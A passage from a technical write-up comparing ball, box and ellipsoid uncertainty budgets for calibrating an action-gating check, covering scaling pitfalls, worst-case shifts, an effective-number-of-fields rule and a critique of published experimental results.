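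The ball's squared score adds the squared errors without rescaling them, so the noisy fields contribute most of it. The radius has no comparably simple formula, but a numerical calculation gives about 0.080.

| Shape | Size at 95% coverage | Reach along a noisy field | Reach along a quiet field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Radius 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Weighted box | 2.63 standard deviations | 0.074 | 0.026 |
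| Diagonal ellipsoid | 3.55 standard deviations | 0.100 | 0.034 |

The ellipsoid extends further than the box along every field, but it can have the same coverage because it leaves out the box's corners. In six dimensions, those corners take up a lot of space. The box has about twice the ellipsoid's volume, and the ball has nearly seven times the ellipsoid's volume.

*Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) cites experiments by Messoudi and colleagues in which ellipsoids also had smaller volumes than boxes at the same joint coverage. But the box in the table has the smaller reach for a limit on a single field, so a smaller volume doesn't always make an action easier for the gate to allow.

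An actual calibration would use a sorted list of scores instead of these formulas, and the result would vary with the sample. With 200 errors, realized coverage one standard deviation low or high would give the ellipsoid a radius of about 3.45 or 3.68 instead of 3.55. If making one budget 3 or 4% larger would eliminate a difference in autonomy, that difference could be due to the calibration sample.

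### What poor scales cost

The guarantee holds for any scales that the engineer fixes before seeing the second part, even bad ones. Only the ratios between the scales affect the budget. Doubling every scale halves the scores and the radius, so the budget stays the same. If the ratios are wrong, the radius grows until the budget contains 95% of the errors, and the budget then extends too far along some fields. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score.

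If an engineer gives all six fields the same scale, the 95% box has a half-width of 0.067 in every field. This is slightly narrower than before along the noisy fields, but 2.6 times wider along the quiet ones. An action subject to a limit on one quiet field then needs a margin of 0.067 instead of 0.026. The check in step 5 would still pass, because coverage is still 95%. An ellipsoid with equal scales is the same as the ball.

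Rescaling the fields by their ranges instead of by their errors can be just as wasteful. Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, describe the same problem in scores based on unscaled norms, where the noisiest field dominates the score and makes the set unnecessarily wide along the others. They fix it by standardizing the errors field by field.

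The scales don't need to be very accurate. With 50 errors, the estimated standard deviation of a Gaussian field is typically off by about 10%, which changes the shape only a little. It therefore makes sense to give the second part more data than the first.

*Conformal Multi-Target Hyperrectangles* (2024) calls a box balanced when every field has the same coverage. The box scaled by standard deviations is balanced, at 99.15% per field. The box with equal scales covers 98.3% in each noisy field and practically 100% in each quiet one. The argument for balance is that all fields matter equally. That is a reasonable default for a forecast, but less convincing for a gate, where the policy weights some fields more than others.

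### Why the scales need their own data

Estimating the scales and the radius from the same errors requires fewer true values, which are hard to obtain, but it tends to make the radius too small. The scales fit those errors better than they fit a new one, so the calibration scores tend to be too low. Formally, the past scores and the new score are no longer exchangeable, so the proof fails at its first step.

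Using the same errors to set the scales and calibrate the box can greatly reduce coverage. In an extreme case, there are 19 past errors in six independent fields, and each field's scale is its largest absolute error. When the box is calibrated on the same 19 errors, the rule selects the largest score, which is exactly 1, so the box extends to the largest past error in each field. A new error stays within the box in any one field with probability 19/20, and in all six with probability (19/20)⁶, which is about 74% rather than 95%. The shortfall can't be detected from the calibration data, because all 19 past errors lie inside the box.

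Standard deviations are less sensitive to individual errors, and the problem shrinks as the sample grows. Fan and Sesia find that reusing the data tends to work well in large samples, although it has no finite-sample guarantee. Splitting the data restores the guarantee, but an even split leaves only half the errors for calibration, and the resulting sets are less stable and often too wide.

For boxes, Fan and Sesia developed a method that avoids the split. If the scales were computed from the n past errors together with the new one, all n + 1 errors would be treated alike and their scores would remain exchangeable. The new error is unknown, so the method allows for the values it might take and builds a box large enough to keep the guarantee. At 95% coverage the method also needs at least 19 errors. It seems most useful when true values are scarce. With thousands of errors, splitting is simpler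 and has little downside.

### Other common mistakes

A box built from a separate 95% interval for each field has less than 95% coverage. In the running example, the half-widths would be 0.055 and 0.019, and all six errors would fall inside the box only 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74%.

The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% among the fields, so each of six fields gets an interval with 99.17% coverage. This is almost exactly right for independent Gaussian errors, giving 2.64 standard deviations when 2.63 would be enough. But the correction must allow for the worst possible dependence between the fields. If all six errors always rose and fell together, 1.96 standard deviations would be enough, and the corrected box would cover 99.17% instead of 95%. The correction also needs more data. Estimating a 99.17% interval conformally takes at least 119 errors, compared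 with 19 for a joint score.

Comparing shapes at an equal radius is also misleading. At r = 3 in the running example, the box covers 98.4% of errors and the ellipsoid covers 82.6%. As in the earlier worked example, the ellipsoid would look better only because it covers less. With the box's calibrated multiplier of 2.63, the ellipsoid would cover 67%. A ball's radius has the units of the fields, so it isn't comparable with either multiplier.

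Scales near zero cause trouble in fields that are nearly always exact, such as a count that is right except after a failed update. If the first part contains no errors in such a field, its scale is zero, and computing the box and ellipsoid scores means dividing by zero. A tiny scale can be just as harmful. Suppose the scale is 0.0001, and 6% of the errors in the second part have size 0.01 in that field. Those errors get scores of at least 100, and since they make up more than 5% of the sample, the radius rises to about 100. The box then extends 100 standard deviations along every other field, so almost no action would pass.

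If only 2% of the errors affected that field, the radius would barely change, but the box would be so thin there that nearly all of those errors would fall outside it, even though overall coverage would still be 95%. A minimum scale avoids both problems. A sensible choice is the smallest error in the field that could matter to the policy, and the engineer should set it before looking at the second part.

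## Which decisions each shape favours at equal coverage

In the six-field example, the ellipsoid extends further than the box along each field, and the box extends further towards its corners. The condition determines which of these matters, so two budgets with the same coverage can give different verdicts on the same record.

### No shape is best for every condition

As in the earlier worked example, if a budget A lies inside a budget B, its worst-case shift can't be larger, so A is at least as good as B for every condition. The converse also holds when both sets are closed (they include their boundary) and convex (they contain the straight line between any two of their points), as all three shapes are. If A contains an error p that lies outside B, some flat surface separates p from B. When w is perpendicular to that surface and points towards p, wᵀp is larger than wᵀe for every e in B,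 so A has the larger worst-case shift for this w.

Two different shapes with equal coverage cannot be nested if the errors have a positive density everywhere, as Gaussian errors do. Under that assumption, any region with positive volume has positive probability. If shape A lay inside a different shape B, the part of B outside A would have positive volume, so B would have greater coverage.

1. B contains some error p that A leaves out. Because A includes its boundary, a small ball around p also lies entirely outside A.
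2. B has volume, since a convex set without volume is flat and would have zero coverage. So B contains a small ball around some other point q, and because B is convex, it also contains the cone that runs from that ball to p.
3. The tip of the cone lies within the small ball around p. It has volume, it belongs to B, and it lies outside A.
4. The tip has positive probability, so B has higher coverage than A.

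When any two of the ball, the box and the ellipsoid have equal coverage, each contains an error that the other leaves out, so each gives the larger shift for some condition. The exception is when the two are the same set, as the ball and the ellipsoid are when all scales are equal.

This comparison depends on the assumption about density. If faults affect only one field at a time, as when a single cached value goes stale, each error has one nonzero entry. Its box score then equals its ellipsoid score, so calibration gives both shapes the same multiplier. At the same coverage, the ellipsoid now lies inside the box, and the box's extra volume contains only errors that never occur, so no condition favours the box.

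The result also covers all possible conditions, but a policy contains only a short list of them. One shape can easily be the best for every condition on that list.

### The shifts in the six-field example

The table below gives the worst-case shift for five conditions, using the unrounded sizes from the calibration (a ball radius of about 0.080, a box multiplier of about 2.63 and an ellipsoid multiplier of about 3.55). Each vector of weights has length one, so the ball's shift always equals its radius.

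Each percentage is the certified autonomy for a given shift, meaning the share of safe decisions that the gate allows. The gate allows a safe decision if its margin is at least as large as the shift. Assuming the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, this share is 1 − shift/0.2.

| The condition weights | Ball | Weighted box | Diagonal ellipsoid | Smallest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy field | 0.080 (60%) | 0.074 (63%) | 0.100 (50%) | Box |
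| One quiet field | 0.080 (60%) | 0.026 (87%) | 0.034 (83%) | Box |
| Three noisy fields equally | 0.080 (60%) | 0.128 (36%) | 0.100 (50%) | Ball |
| Three quiet fields equally | 0.080 (60%) | 0.044 (78%) | 0.034 (83%) | Ellipsoid |
| All six fields equally | 0.080 (60%) | 0.122 (39%) | 0.074 (63%) | Ellipsoid |

Each shape is best for some decisions. The box has the smallest shift when a condition limits one field, but its advantage shrinks as soon as a condition adds fields together. Spreading the weight from one noisy field to three leaves the ellipsoid's shift at 0.100 but multiplies the box's by √3, because the box allows all three errors to be at their worst at once.

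Over all conditions with weights of length one, the ellipsoid's shift ranges from 0.034 to 0.100 and the box's from 0.026 to 0.135. The box's shift is largest when the weights point straight at a corner. The box is therefore the riskier choice for an engineer who doesn't know what the policy will look like.

The percentages depend heavily on the assumed margins, and shape matters most when decisions lie close to their limits. If the margins ran only from 0 to 0.1, the condition on all six fields would pass 20% of decisions under the ball, none under the box, and 26% under the ellipsoid. If they ran from 0 to 2, every shape would pass at least 93%.

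A policy with several conditions can also favour a shape that isn't the best for any one of them. Suppose an action must satisfy both a limit on one noisy field and a limit that weights all six fields equally, with independent margins spread between 0 and 0.2. The gate allows an action only if it passes both tests, so the share of actions allowed is the product of the shares that pass each test.

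- The ball allows 0.60 × 0.60, or 36%.
- The box allows 0.63 × 0.39, or 25%.
- The ellipsoid allows 0.50 × 0.63, or 32%.

The box is best for the single field and the ellipsoid is best for the sum, but the ball is best overall because it does moderately well on both. The engineer therefore has to run the whole policy to pick a shape, rather than count the conditions that favour each one.

### Box or ellipsoid: the effective number of fields

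A short calculation shows which conditions favour the box over the ellipsoid. Write r_B and r_E for their calibrated multipliers. The box has the smaller shift when

r_B Σ aᵢ|wᵢ| < r_E √(Σ aᵢ²wᵢ²).

Both sides are positive, so squaring and rearranging gives

(Σ aᵢ|wᵢ|)² / Σ aᵢ²wᵢ² < (r_E / r_B)².

The left side is the effective number of fields. It depends on the products aᵢ|wᵢ|, which measure how much a typical error in each field moves the weighted sum. If m fields contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the effective number is m. It ranges from 1 to k, the number of fields in the record. The condition that weights all six fields equally has an effective number of 4.9 rather than 6, because the noisy fields contribute almost three times as much as the quiet ones.

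The right side is a threshold that depends only on the calibration. For independent Gaussian errors at 95% coverage, it takes these values:

| Fields in the record | Box multiplier | Ellipsoid multiplier | Box wins below this effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.45 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.63 | 3.55 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 5.60 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 3.28 | 8.22 | 6.3 |

With six fields, two equal contributions are enough to favour the ellipsoid, since 2 is above the threshold of 1.8. If only two fields contribute, the box is better when the smaller contribution is less than about 52% of the larger.

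Large records favour the box because the ellipsoid's multiplier grows roughly as the square root of the number of fields, while the box's multiplier barely grows. If a record has 50 fields and a condition limits just one of them, the ellipsoid requires a margin of 8.22 standard deviations and the box requires 3.28, although the other 49 fields don't affect whether the action is safe.

The threshold is different for errors that aren't Gaussian, but an engineer can find it by calibrating both shapes and squaring the ratio of their multipliers, r_E/r_B. The ellipsoid score is the Euclidean length of the list of scaled errors, and the box score is the largest absolute value in that list, so the ellipsoid score is always between 1 and √k times the box score. The same bounds hold for their 95% points, r_E and r_B, so the threshold always lies between 1 and k. It is 1 when faults affect one field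 at a time, and k when all the scaled errors are always equal in size.

One consequence needs no assumption about the errors. A condition on a single field has an effective number of 1, so the box is always at least as good as the ellipsoid there. For a policy made up entirely of single-field limits, an engineer can rule out the ellipsoid without looking at any data. Such limits are common. The credit-check rule is one, and so are the French income ceilings that Delattre and colleagues tested. (If the record has only one numerical field, the question disappears, because all three shapes are then the same interval.)

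In the earlier example with a risk score and a latency, the contributions were 0.30 and 0.08, which gives an effective number of 1.5. That is above the two-field threshold of 1.2, so the ellipsoid should beat the box at equal coverage. Suppose the box with half-widths 0.1 and 0.02 covers 95% of independent Gaussian errors, with the same coverage in each field. To match that coverage, the ellipsoid must grow by 9%, which raises its worst-case sum from 3.96 to 3.99. The matching ball has a radius of 0.088 and a worst-case sum of 4.09. The limit is 4, so the payment still narrowly passes under the ellipsoid but goes to review under the box or the ball.

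*Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (2018) makes the same comparison for sequential experiments. In the Gaussian case, it bounds a weighted sum of K unknown averages using either a box or an ellipse. The box bound depends on the sum of the absolute weights and the ellipse bound on their Euclidean length, which can be smaller by a factor of √K. The ellipse bound also has another term that grows with K, so its advantage is clearest when the permitted failure probability is very small. Likewise, in the six-field example, the threshold falls from 1.8 to 1.6 at 99.9% coverage, and slightly fewer conditions favour the box.

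### When the ball beats the ellipsoid

If R is the ball's radius, the ball has the smaller shift when R‖w‖₂ < r_E √(Σ aᵢ²wᵢ²), or equivalently when

R / r_E < √(Σ aᵢ²wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ²).

The right side is a kind of average of the fields' scales, with each field counted in proportion to its squared weight. In the six-field example, the left side is 0.0226. The noisy fields have a scale of 0.0281 and the quiet ones 0.0097, so the average exceeds 0.0226 only if the noisy fields have more than about 60% of the squared weight. Equal weights give them 50%, which is why the ellipsoid narrowly wins in the last row of the table.

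An inequality in *Schur properties of convolutions of gamma random variables* (Roosta-Khorasani and Székely, 2016) explains why equal weights fall short. It generalises Bakirov's inequality about weighted sums of squared standard Gaussians. For a fixed total weight, making the weights more even makes the sum more likely to stay below any given value greater than twice that total.

The ball's squared score is such a sum, with weights aᵢ². Let ā be the root mean square of the scales aᵢ. If every field had the scale ā, the weights would be equal and a ball of radius r_E·ā would coincide with the ellipsoid. With uneven scales, a ball of that radius covers at most 95% of the errors. So the calibrated radius R must be at least r_E·ā, and R/r_E is at least ā.

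The ball can therefore beat the ellipsoid only if the policy's average scale exceeds ā, so the policy must give more weight to the noisier fields. With equal weights, the average is exactly ā, and the ball can't beat the ellipsoid. The inequality applies here only when r_E² exceeds 2k. At 95% coverage, this is true for up to seven fields (14.07 > 14) but not for eight (15.51 < 16). For many fields, a normal approximation to the ball's squared score suggests the same conclusion.

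A policy can depend most on its noisiest fields. A risk score, for example, can be both the least reliable number in a record and the one with the most weight. The ball can then give a smaller shift than the ellipsoid, but only to a limited extent. A ball with 95% coverage must reach at least 1.96 standard deviations along the noisiest field, because otherwise errors in that field alone would fall outside it more than 5% of the time. With six fields, the ball's shift is therefore never less than 55% of the ellipsoid's. There is no such limit on how much larger the ball's shift can be for a quiet field. It is 2.3 times the ellipsoid's in the example, and would be 10 times or more if the quiet fields had little enough noise.

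### Why volume is a poor guide

At equal coverage, a budget with a smaller volume can still give a larger shift for some decisions. In the six-field example, the ball has by far the largest volume of the three shapes, but it gives the smallest shift for a sum of the three noisy fields and a much smaller shift than the box for a sum of all six.

For independent Gaussian errors, the ellipsoid has the smallest volume of any set with 95% coverage, because it contains exactly the errors with the highest density. It still has the largest shift of the three shapes for a limit on one noisy field.

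A set's volume depends on its extent in every direction, but the gate uses only the directions in the policy. If no condition involves a certain field, stretching the box tenfold along that field multiplies its volume by ten and changes no verdict. The stretch also raises coverage a little, so the engineer could then shrink the box along the fields that matter.

Which shape is most conservative depends on whether the sets are compared at equal radius or equal coverage. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a paper on the strength of structures, calls the box "the most conservative" of the usual sets. This is correct for the sets it compares, which all have radius 1, but at equal coverage it is false for a limit on a single field.

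### The same choice in statistics

Statisticians have long faced a form of this choice when they estimate several quantities and want a 95% probability that all the intervals are correct. One method widens every separate interval by a common factor, so that together the intervals form a box. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) applies this method to measures of forecasting skill.

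The factor can come from the Bonferroni correction or the max-t method. The max-t factor is the 95% point of the largest standardised error, calculated using the estimated correlations between the errors. The weighted box is calibrated in much the same way. *Near-boundary asymptotics for profile score statistics* (2026) shows that the max-t factor always lies between 1.96, the factor for one interval, and the Bonferroni factor. The difference between the two methods is often small. For 210 intervals, *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a factor of 3.675 for Bonferroni and 3.513 for max-t.

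Henry Scheffé's 1953 method corresponds to the ellipsoid. It gives an interval for every weighted sum of the estimates at once, including sums the analyst chooses after seeing the data. In large samples with independent estimates, the half-width of the interval for a sum with weights w has the same formula as the ellipsoid's worst-case shift, with the estimates' standard errors as the scales. For 210 independent estimates, the multiplier in that formula would be 15.6.

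Scheffé's intervals are wide because they are valid for any question. *SCoRE Sets* (2023) describes this drawback as low power to detect real effects. A gate with the same drawback sends safe actions to review. Statisticians usually recommend Bonferroni for a short list of comparisons fixed in advance and Scheffé for a free choice among weighted sums. This agrees with the rule above, because a list of single-field limits favours the box and conditions that combine many fields favour the ellipsoid.

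*Assessing and Visualizing Simultaneous Simulation Error* (2019) chooses boxes partly because an ellipsoid is hard to picture in more than two dimensions, while a reader can take in a box as a list of intervals. This reason for statisticians to prefer boxes doesn't apply to a gate, which only has to compare a number with a margin. For two estimates, *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (2025) draws both regions on one graph and points out that each covers some combinations that the other misses, as the proof above implies.

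### How much all three shapes overprotect

Suppose the policy has one condition, the engineer knows it in advance, and a 5% chance of breaking it is acceptable for an action that only just passes. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, their weighted sum wᵀe is Gaussian with standard deviation √(Σ aᵢ²wᵢ²). Only upward errors can break the condition, so a margin of 1.645 standard deviations is enough.

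The six-field ellipsoid requires a margin of 3.55 standard deviations, whatever the weights. A Gaussian error exceeds that about 0.02% of the time, so the gate is about 260 times stricter than the engineer asked for. The other two shapes also require more than 1.645, and how much more depends on the condition.

| The condition weights | Ball | Weighted box | Diagonal ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
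| One noisy field | 2.86 | 2.63 | 3.55 |
| One quiet field | 8.29 | 2.63 | 3.55 |
| Three noisy fields equally | 2.86 | 4.56 | 3.55 |
| Three quiet fields equally | 8.29 | 4.56 | 3.55 |
| All six fields equally | 3.83 | 5.80 | 3.55 |

Even the smallest required margin, 2.63 standard deviations of wᵀe, leaves only a 0.4% chance that wᵀe exceeds it. The box's margin of 5.80 standard deviations leaves a chance of about 3 in a billion.

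The excess arises because coverage counts every error outside the budget as a failure, although most of these errors are harmless. An error can fall outside the budget because it lowers the weighted sum or because it is large in a field that the condition ignores. Gorissen and colleagues give an extreme example. A budget that contains only the zero error has zero coverage, yet a condition with no margin still holds half the time if the errors are symmetric.

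According to the source, people sometimes confuse coverage with protection when building these sets. Its example is an ellipsoid that contains half of all errors in ten independent fields. It gives the chance of breaking a condition as 7 × 10⁻²¹, but that calculation uses the square of the radius, 9.3, instead of the radius, which is about 3.06. The correct chance is about 0.1%. The source's conclusion still holds because 0.1% is far from 50%.

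Coverage of 95% is thus sufficient for a 5% risk but not necessary. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the worst case over a set with that coverage is always at least as bad as the 95% point of the loss. The minimum is higher for budgets that are symmetric around zero, as all three shapes here are. The largest and smallest values of wᵀe over such a budget are equal and opposite, and at least 95% of errors must fall between them, so Gaussian errors require a margin of at least 1.96 standard deviations of wᵀe.

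*Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) shows that a closed, bounded and convex budget limits the risk of breaking each linear condition to 5% if and only if its worst-case shift is at least the 95% point of wᵀe for every w. For independent Gaussian errors in six fields, an ellipsoid with a multiplier of 1.645 meets this requirement exactly, though it contains only about 16% of the errors. It lies inside the ellipsoid with 95% coverage, so it is better for every condition. This doesn't contradict the no-dominance result, because the two sets have different coverage.

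For the condition on all six fields, a multiplier of 1.645 reduces the required margin from 0.074 to 0.035. With margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, autonomy rises from 63% to 83%. Changing from the ball to the ellipsoid raised autonomy by only three percentage points on the same condition.

The benefit of the extra protection is that, with 95% coverage, all the conditions that passed their tests hold at the same time with at least 95% probability, however many there are. A policy with several conditions needs some of this protection. The simplest approach, which Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus also describe, applies the Bonferroni correction to the conditions. With 12 conditions, each is allowed about a 0.4% chance of error and needs 2.64 standard deviations. The correction would require the ellipsoid's 3.55 standard deviations at about 260 conditions.

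Full coverage also remains valid when the policy changes, as long as the errors stay the same. An engineer who instead calibrates to the current conditions, as a later section describes, has to recheck the calibration whenever someone edits a weight.

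## What the experiments measured

The percentages in the six-field example came from assumed errors and margins. In the appendix to their paper, Delattre and colleagues measure how many decisions a gate allows under each shape at equal coverage. Other researchers have compared boxes with ellipsoids for choosing portfolios and for certifying the best of several options, and the ellipsoid did not always perform better.

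### Three shapes under one policy

The policy in the experiment is affine and reads six numerical fields. Delattre and colleagues sized each budget to contain 95% of the errors in one part of their fault data. They then fixed the budget, applied the exact test for its shape, and evaluated the gate on separate data. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Budget | Coverage on separate data | Certified autonomy | False allows |
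|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | about 0.95 | 0.45 | about 0.038 |
| Weighted box | about 0.95 | 0.48 | about 0.038 |
| Diagonal ellipsoid | about 0.95 | 0.62 | about 0.038 |

Replacing the ball with the ellipsoid let the gate allow 17 more of every 100 decisions, so reviews fell from 55 to 38. The box also has a separate width for each field but gained only 3 points over the ball, so separate scales alone don't explain the ellipsoid's gain.

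The appendix gives no spread across the five seeds and no size for the calibration set, so it's hard to judge how much of each difference is noise. As a rough guide, if the policy had one condition and the margins were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the box would have to shrink by 27% to match the ellipsoid's autonomy but grow by only 6% to match the ball's. With 200 calibration errors, the size of a box typically varies by about 4%, and averaging over five independent calibrations would reduce that to about 2%. The ellipsoid's lead is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but the order of the box and the ball is less certain.

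### Where the false allows came from

An exact test can allow an unsafe action only if the error falls outside the budget, so Delattre and colleagues attribute the false allows to such escapes.

Other results support this. In the fixed-radius test described earlier, false allows appeared only once the errors exceeded the budget. The rate of 0.038 is also below the escape rate of 0.05, and it is the same for three shapes that each use a different formula. A mistake in one formula would probably have raised the rate for that shape alone. Counting the false allows whose error lay inside the budget would be a direct check. That count should be zero, but the appendix doesn't include it.

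The size of the rate is harder to explain. Elsewhere in the paper, the false-allow rate is a share of the actions that the gate allows, and 0.038 presumably is too. It can't easily be a share of all decisions. If errors are independent of the observed record, only 5% of allowed actions coincide with an escape, so a gate that allows at most 62% of decisions could produce false allows in at most 3.1% of all decisions, which is less than the reported 3.8%.

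As a share of allowed actions, 0.038 means that about three out of four escapes made the action unsafe. Independent Gaussian errors would make far fewer allowed actions unsafe. In the six-field example, they would give an action that only just passes under the ellipsoid a 0.02% chance of breaking a given condition. Even if every allowed action only just passed, the policy would need almost 200 conditions for 3.8% of allowed actions to be unsafe.

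If the errors were independent and Gaussian, the rates would also differ between shapes. An action that only just passes the condition weighting all six fields equally would be about three times more likely to be unsafe under the ellipsoid than under the ball, and tens of thousands of times more likely under the ellipsoid than under the box. Equal rates of 0.038 don't fit that assumption.

A second argument works for many other distributions. Suppose the policy has only one condition and every error is as likely as its opposite. If an error breaks the condition for an allowed action, the opposite error does not. All three budgets are symmetric around zero, so if one of these errors escapes, the other does too. At most half of the escapes can then cause a false allow, which limits the rate to 2.5%. So either the policy had several conditions, or the errors were skewed towards the unsafe side,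 or they depended on the record.

A mixture of many small errors and a few very large ones could plausibly explain both the high rate and why it is equal across shapes. If about one fault in twenty causes an error several times larger than the budget, calibration at 95% leaves those faults out under every shape. If the policy also has conditions facing in different directions, most of those errors would break one of them. The paper's fault catalogue includes such cases. For instance, when two cached entries share a key, the 95th percentile of the error's length is about 12 times the standard radius of 0.10. But the appendix doesn't identify the faults in this experiment.

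If the explanation is right, changing the shape would do little to reduce the 3.8%. The operator would have to catch the large faults before they reach the gate.

### Which decisions the autonomy figures count

The autonomy figures are also inconsistent with their definition. Delattre and colleagues define certified autonomy as the share of robust-safe decisions that the gate allows, where robust-safe means safe for every error in the budget. An exact test allows all of these by definition, so it should score 1.00, as it does in three other tables in the appendix. But here three exact tests score between 0.45 and 0.62, so the figures must refer to a larger set of decisions, which the appendix doesn't define.

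In its study of French income ceilings, the paper also applies the label for robust-safe decisions to the allow rates of 0.34 and 0.22 quoted earlier, although these too come from an exact test. The paper seems to use one label for two different measures.

The reported figures could be shares of all decisions or only of those that are safe at the observed record. The choice changes the figures but not their ratios, because an exact gate allows only decisions that belong to both sets. Suppose the figures are shares of all decisions, and 80% of decisions are safe at the observed record. As shares of the safe decisions, they would be 0.56 for the ball, 0.60 for the box and 0.78 for the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid would still allow 38% more decisions than the ball.

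The missing definition prevents comparisons with other experiments. For instance, Delattre and colleagues also report that the exact gate cleared 46.1% of all decisions on server measurements, but readers can't tell whether 0.45 is better or worse.

### What kind of policy fits the results

The box is never worse than the ellipsoid on single-field limits, so the ellipsoid's lead means at least one condition combined several fields. This agrees with the description of the policy as "multivariate-affine", but the appendix doesn't give the weights.

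The six-field example shows what kinds of weights could produce the measured pattern. The table below uses the example's calibrated sizes, with three noisy fields and three quiet ones. Each calculated row assumes one condition and margins spread evenly from zero to a maximum, which is set so that the ellipsoid's autonomy is 0.62.

| The condition weights | Ball | Weighted box | Diagonal ellipsoid |
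|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result, weights unknown | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| One noisy and three quiet fields equally | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| All six fields equally | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| One quiet field | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

A condition on one noisy field and three quiet ones comes close to the measured result. Weighting all six fields equally would put the box well below the ball, which doesn't match the measurements. So the results fit a policy that depends on several fields, with most of the weight on the quieter ones.

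Other combinations of weights, scales and margins could fit equally well. The false allows also suggest that the errors weren't Gaussian, so the close match in the second row may be a coincidence. The weights and field scales would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give the scales for this experiment either.

The experiment also tests only one coverage level and one number of fields. It doesn't include a tilted ellipsoid, which could have done better than all three shapes if the faults tended to disturb several fields together. The evidence for the diagonal ellipsoid is strong for this policy and these faults, but it doesn't show how often real policies resemble this one.

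### Portfolios at equal coverage

In the next three studies, the system chooses its own plan, so the shape affects both the plan and its guarantee.

*Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared boxes and ellipsoids on portfolios of 15 US stocks, drawn at random from a pool of 64, with data from 2012 to 2020. For each day, a model predicts a set of possible returns, and the system picks the portfolio with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. That worst-case loss is the risk certificate, and lower is better. The guarantee holds if the actual loss that day is no larger than the certificate.

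The experiments sized the sets in two ways. In the first, the set had to contain the actual returns on 90% of days, which is coverage in the sense used so far. In the second, the guarantee had to hold on 90% of days, even if the returns often fell outside the set. The experiments also used both methods at 80%.

| Target | Box: certificate | Ellipsoid: certificate | Box: average loss | Ellipsoid: average loss |
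|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% coverage | 3.794 | 6.345 | −0.051 | −0.069 |
| 80% coverage | 3.017 | 6.195 | −0.054 | −0.046 |
| Guarantee holds 90% of the time | 1.160 | 1.028 | −0.055 | −0.077 |
| Guarantee holds 80% of the time | 0.731 | 0.701 | −0.059 | −0.075 |

At 90% coverage, the box's certificate was 40% lower than the ellipsoid's. When the sets only had to make the guarantee hold, the ellipsoid's certificate was 11% lower than the box's. The ellipsoid's portfolios earned more in three of the four comparisons, including the one at 90% coverage, so the shape with the better guarantee didn't always lead to the better portfolio.

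The calculation of overprotection in the previous section would predict this reversal, since an ellipsoid with fixed coverage grows with the number of uncertain values. Under the coverage target, the guarantee held on 99.9% of days for both shapes, well above the required 90%. Hu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two stocks. A circle that covers 90% of outcomes gives a certificate of 1.93, and the guarantee holds 98% of the time. Shrinking the circle until it covers only 56% of outcomes lowers the certificate to 1.25, and the guarantee still holds 90% of the time.

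The results don't include the portfolio weights, so we can't check whether the box's win agrees with the effective-number rule. For 15 independent Gaussian values at 90% coverage, the threshold would be about 3.1, so the box would win if most of the risk came from three stocks or fewer. That threshold may not apply here, because the ellipsoid uses the full covariance matrix instead of only a scale for each stock, and returns on different stocks are rarely independent.

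Hu and colleagues also tested both shapes on buying and selling electricity with a battery over 24 hours. They published those results only in separate charts for each shape, with the losses transformed to fit the scale, so the two shapes are hard to compare numerically.

*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) compares three simple sets at about 90% coverage: a box whose widths come from the Bonferroni correction, and two conformal sets, one based on the maximum norm and one on the Euclidean norm. No set is consistently best.

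| Set | Coverage | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni box | 0.910 | 0.279 ± 0.110 | 0.047 ± 0.009 |
| Maximum norm | 0.907 | 0.386 ± 0.109 | 0.038 ± 0.007 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.905 | 0.339 ± 0.104 | 0.076 ± 0.006 |

The Bonferroni box had the lowest worst-case cost of the three sets, and the maximum-norm set had the lowest regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best decision in hindsight. In worst-case cost, these two sets differ more from each other than either does from the Euclidean set. A likely reason is that the Bonferroni box fits a width to each value, while a plain maximum norm gives every value the same width. If so, the scales mattered at least as much as the shape. However, the differences in worst-case cost are no larger than the reported spreads. Averages like these can't confirm or refute the effective-number rule, which requires the weights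 of each decision and the scale of each error.

In *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025), the best shape also depended on the measure. Plans based on an ellipsoid had the lowest maximum cost. Plans based on a box had the lowest average cost, but their maximum cost was much higher. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* concludes that the ellipsoid mostly did better overall. However, each plotted result has its own probability, so the results don't compare the shapes at one fixed coverage. The maximum cost is the closer analogy for a gate, because a certificate depends on the worst case.

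### Certified choices from noisy measurements

*Certifying Distributionally Robust Decisions from Projection Observations* (Ahadi and Paynabar, 2026) studies a system that has to find the option with the lowest risk, defined as the mean cost plus one standard deviation. The system collects noisy measurements related to the options and stops at one of several checkpoints fixed in advance if one option is best for every mean and variance in a confidence set. Otherwise it returns "unresolved", much as a gate sends an action to review. The permitted chance of a wrong choice is 5%.

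The confidence set was built in two ways, as a box and as an ellipsoid. The box has a separate interval for each estimated mean and variance. The ellipsoid has a scale for each estimate and one joint radius, like the diagonal ellipsoid in this comparison. The question was how many measurements each set needs to guarantee that the certificate succeeds, except with the permitted probability of failure.

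| Case | Estimated values | Ellipsoid | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measurement types, largest gap between options | 4 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Two measurement types, smallest gap | 4 | 1,536,000 | 3,072,000 |
| Three measurement types | 6 | 196,608,000 | 393,216,000 |
| Seven measurement types | 14 | 384,000 | 1,536,000 |

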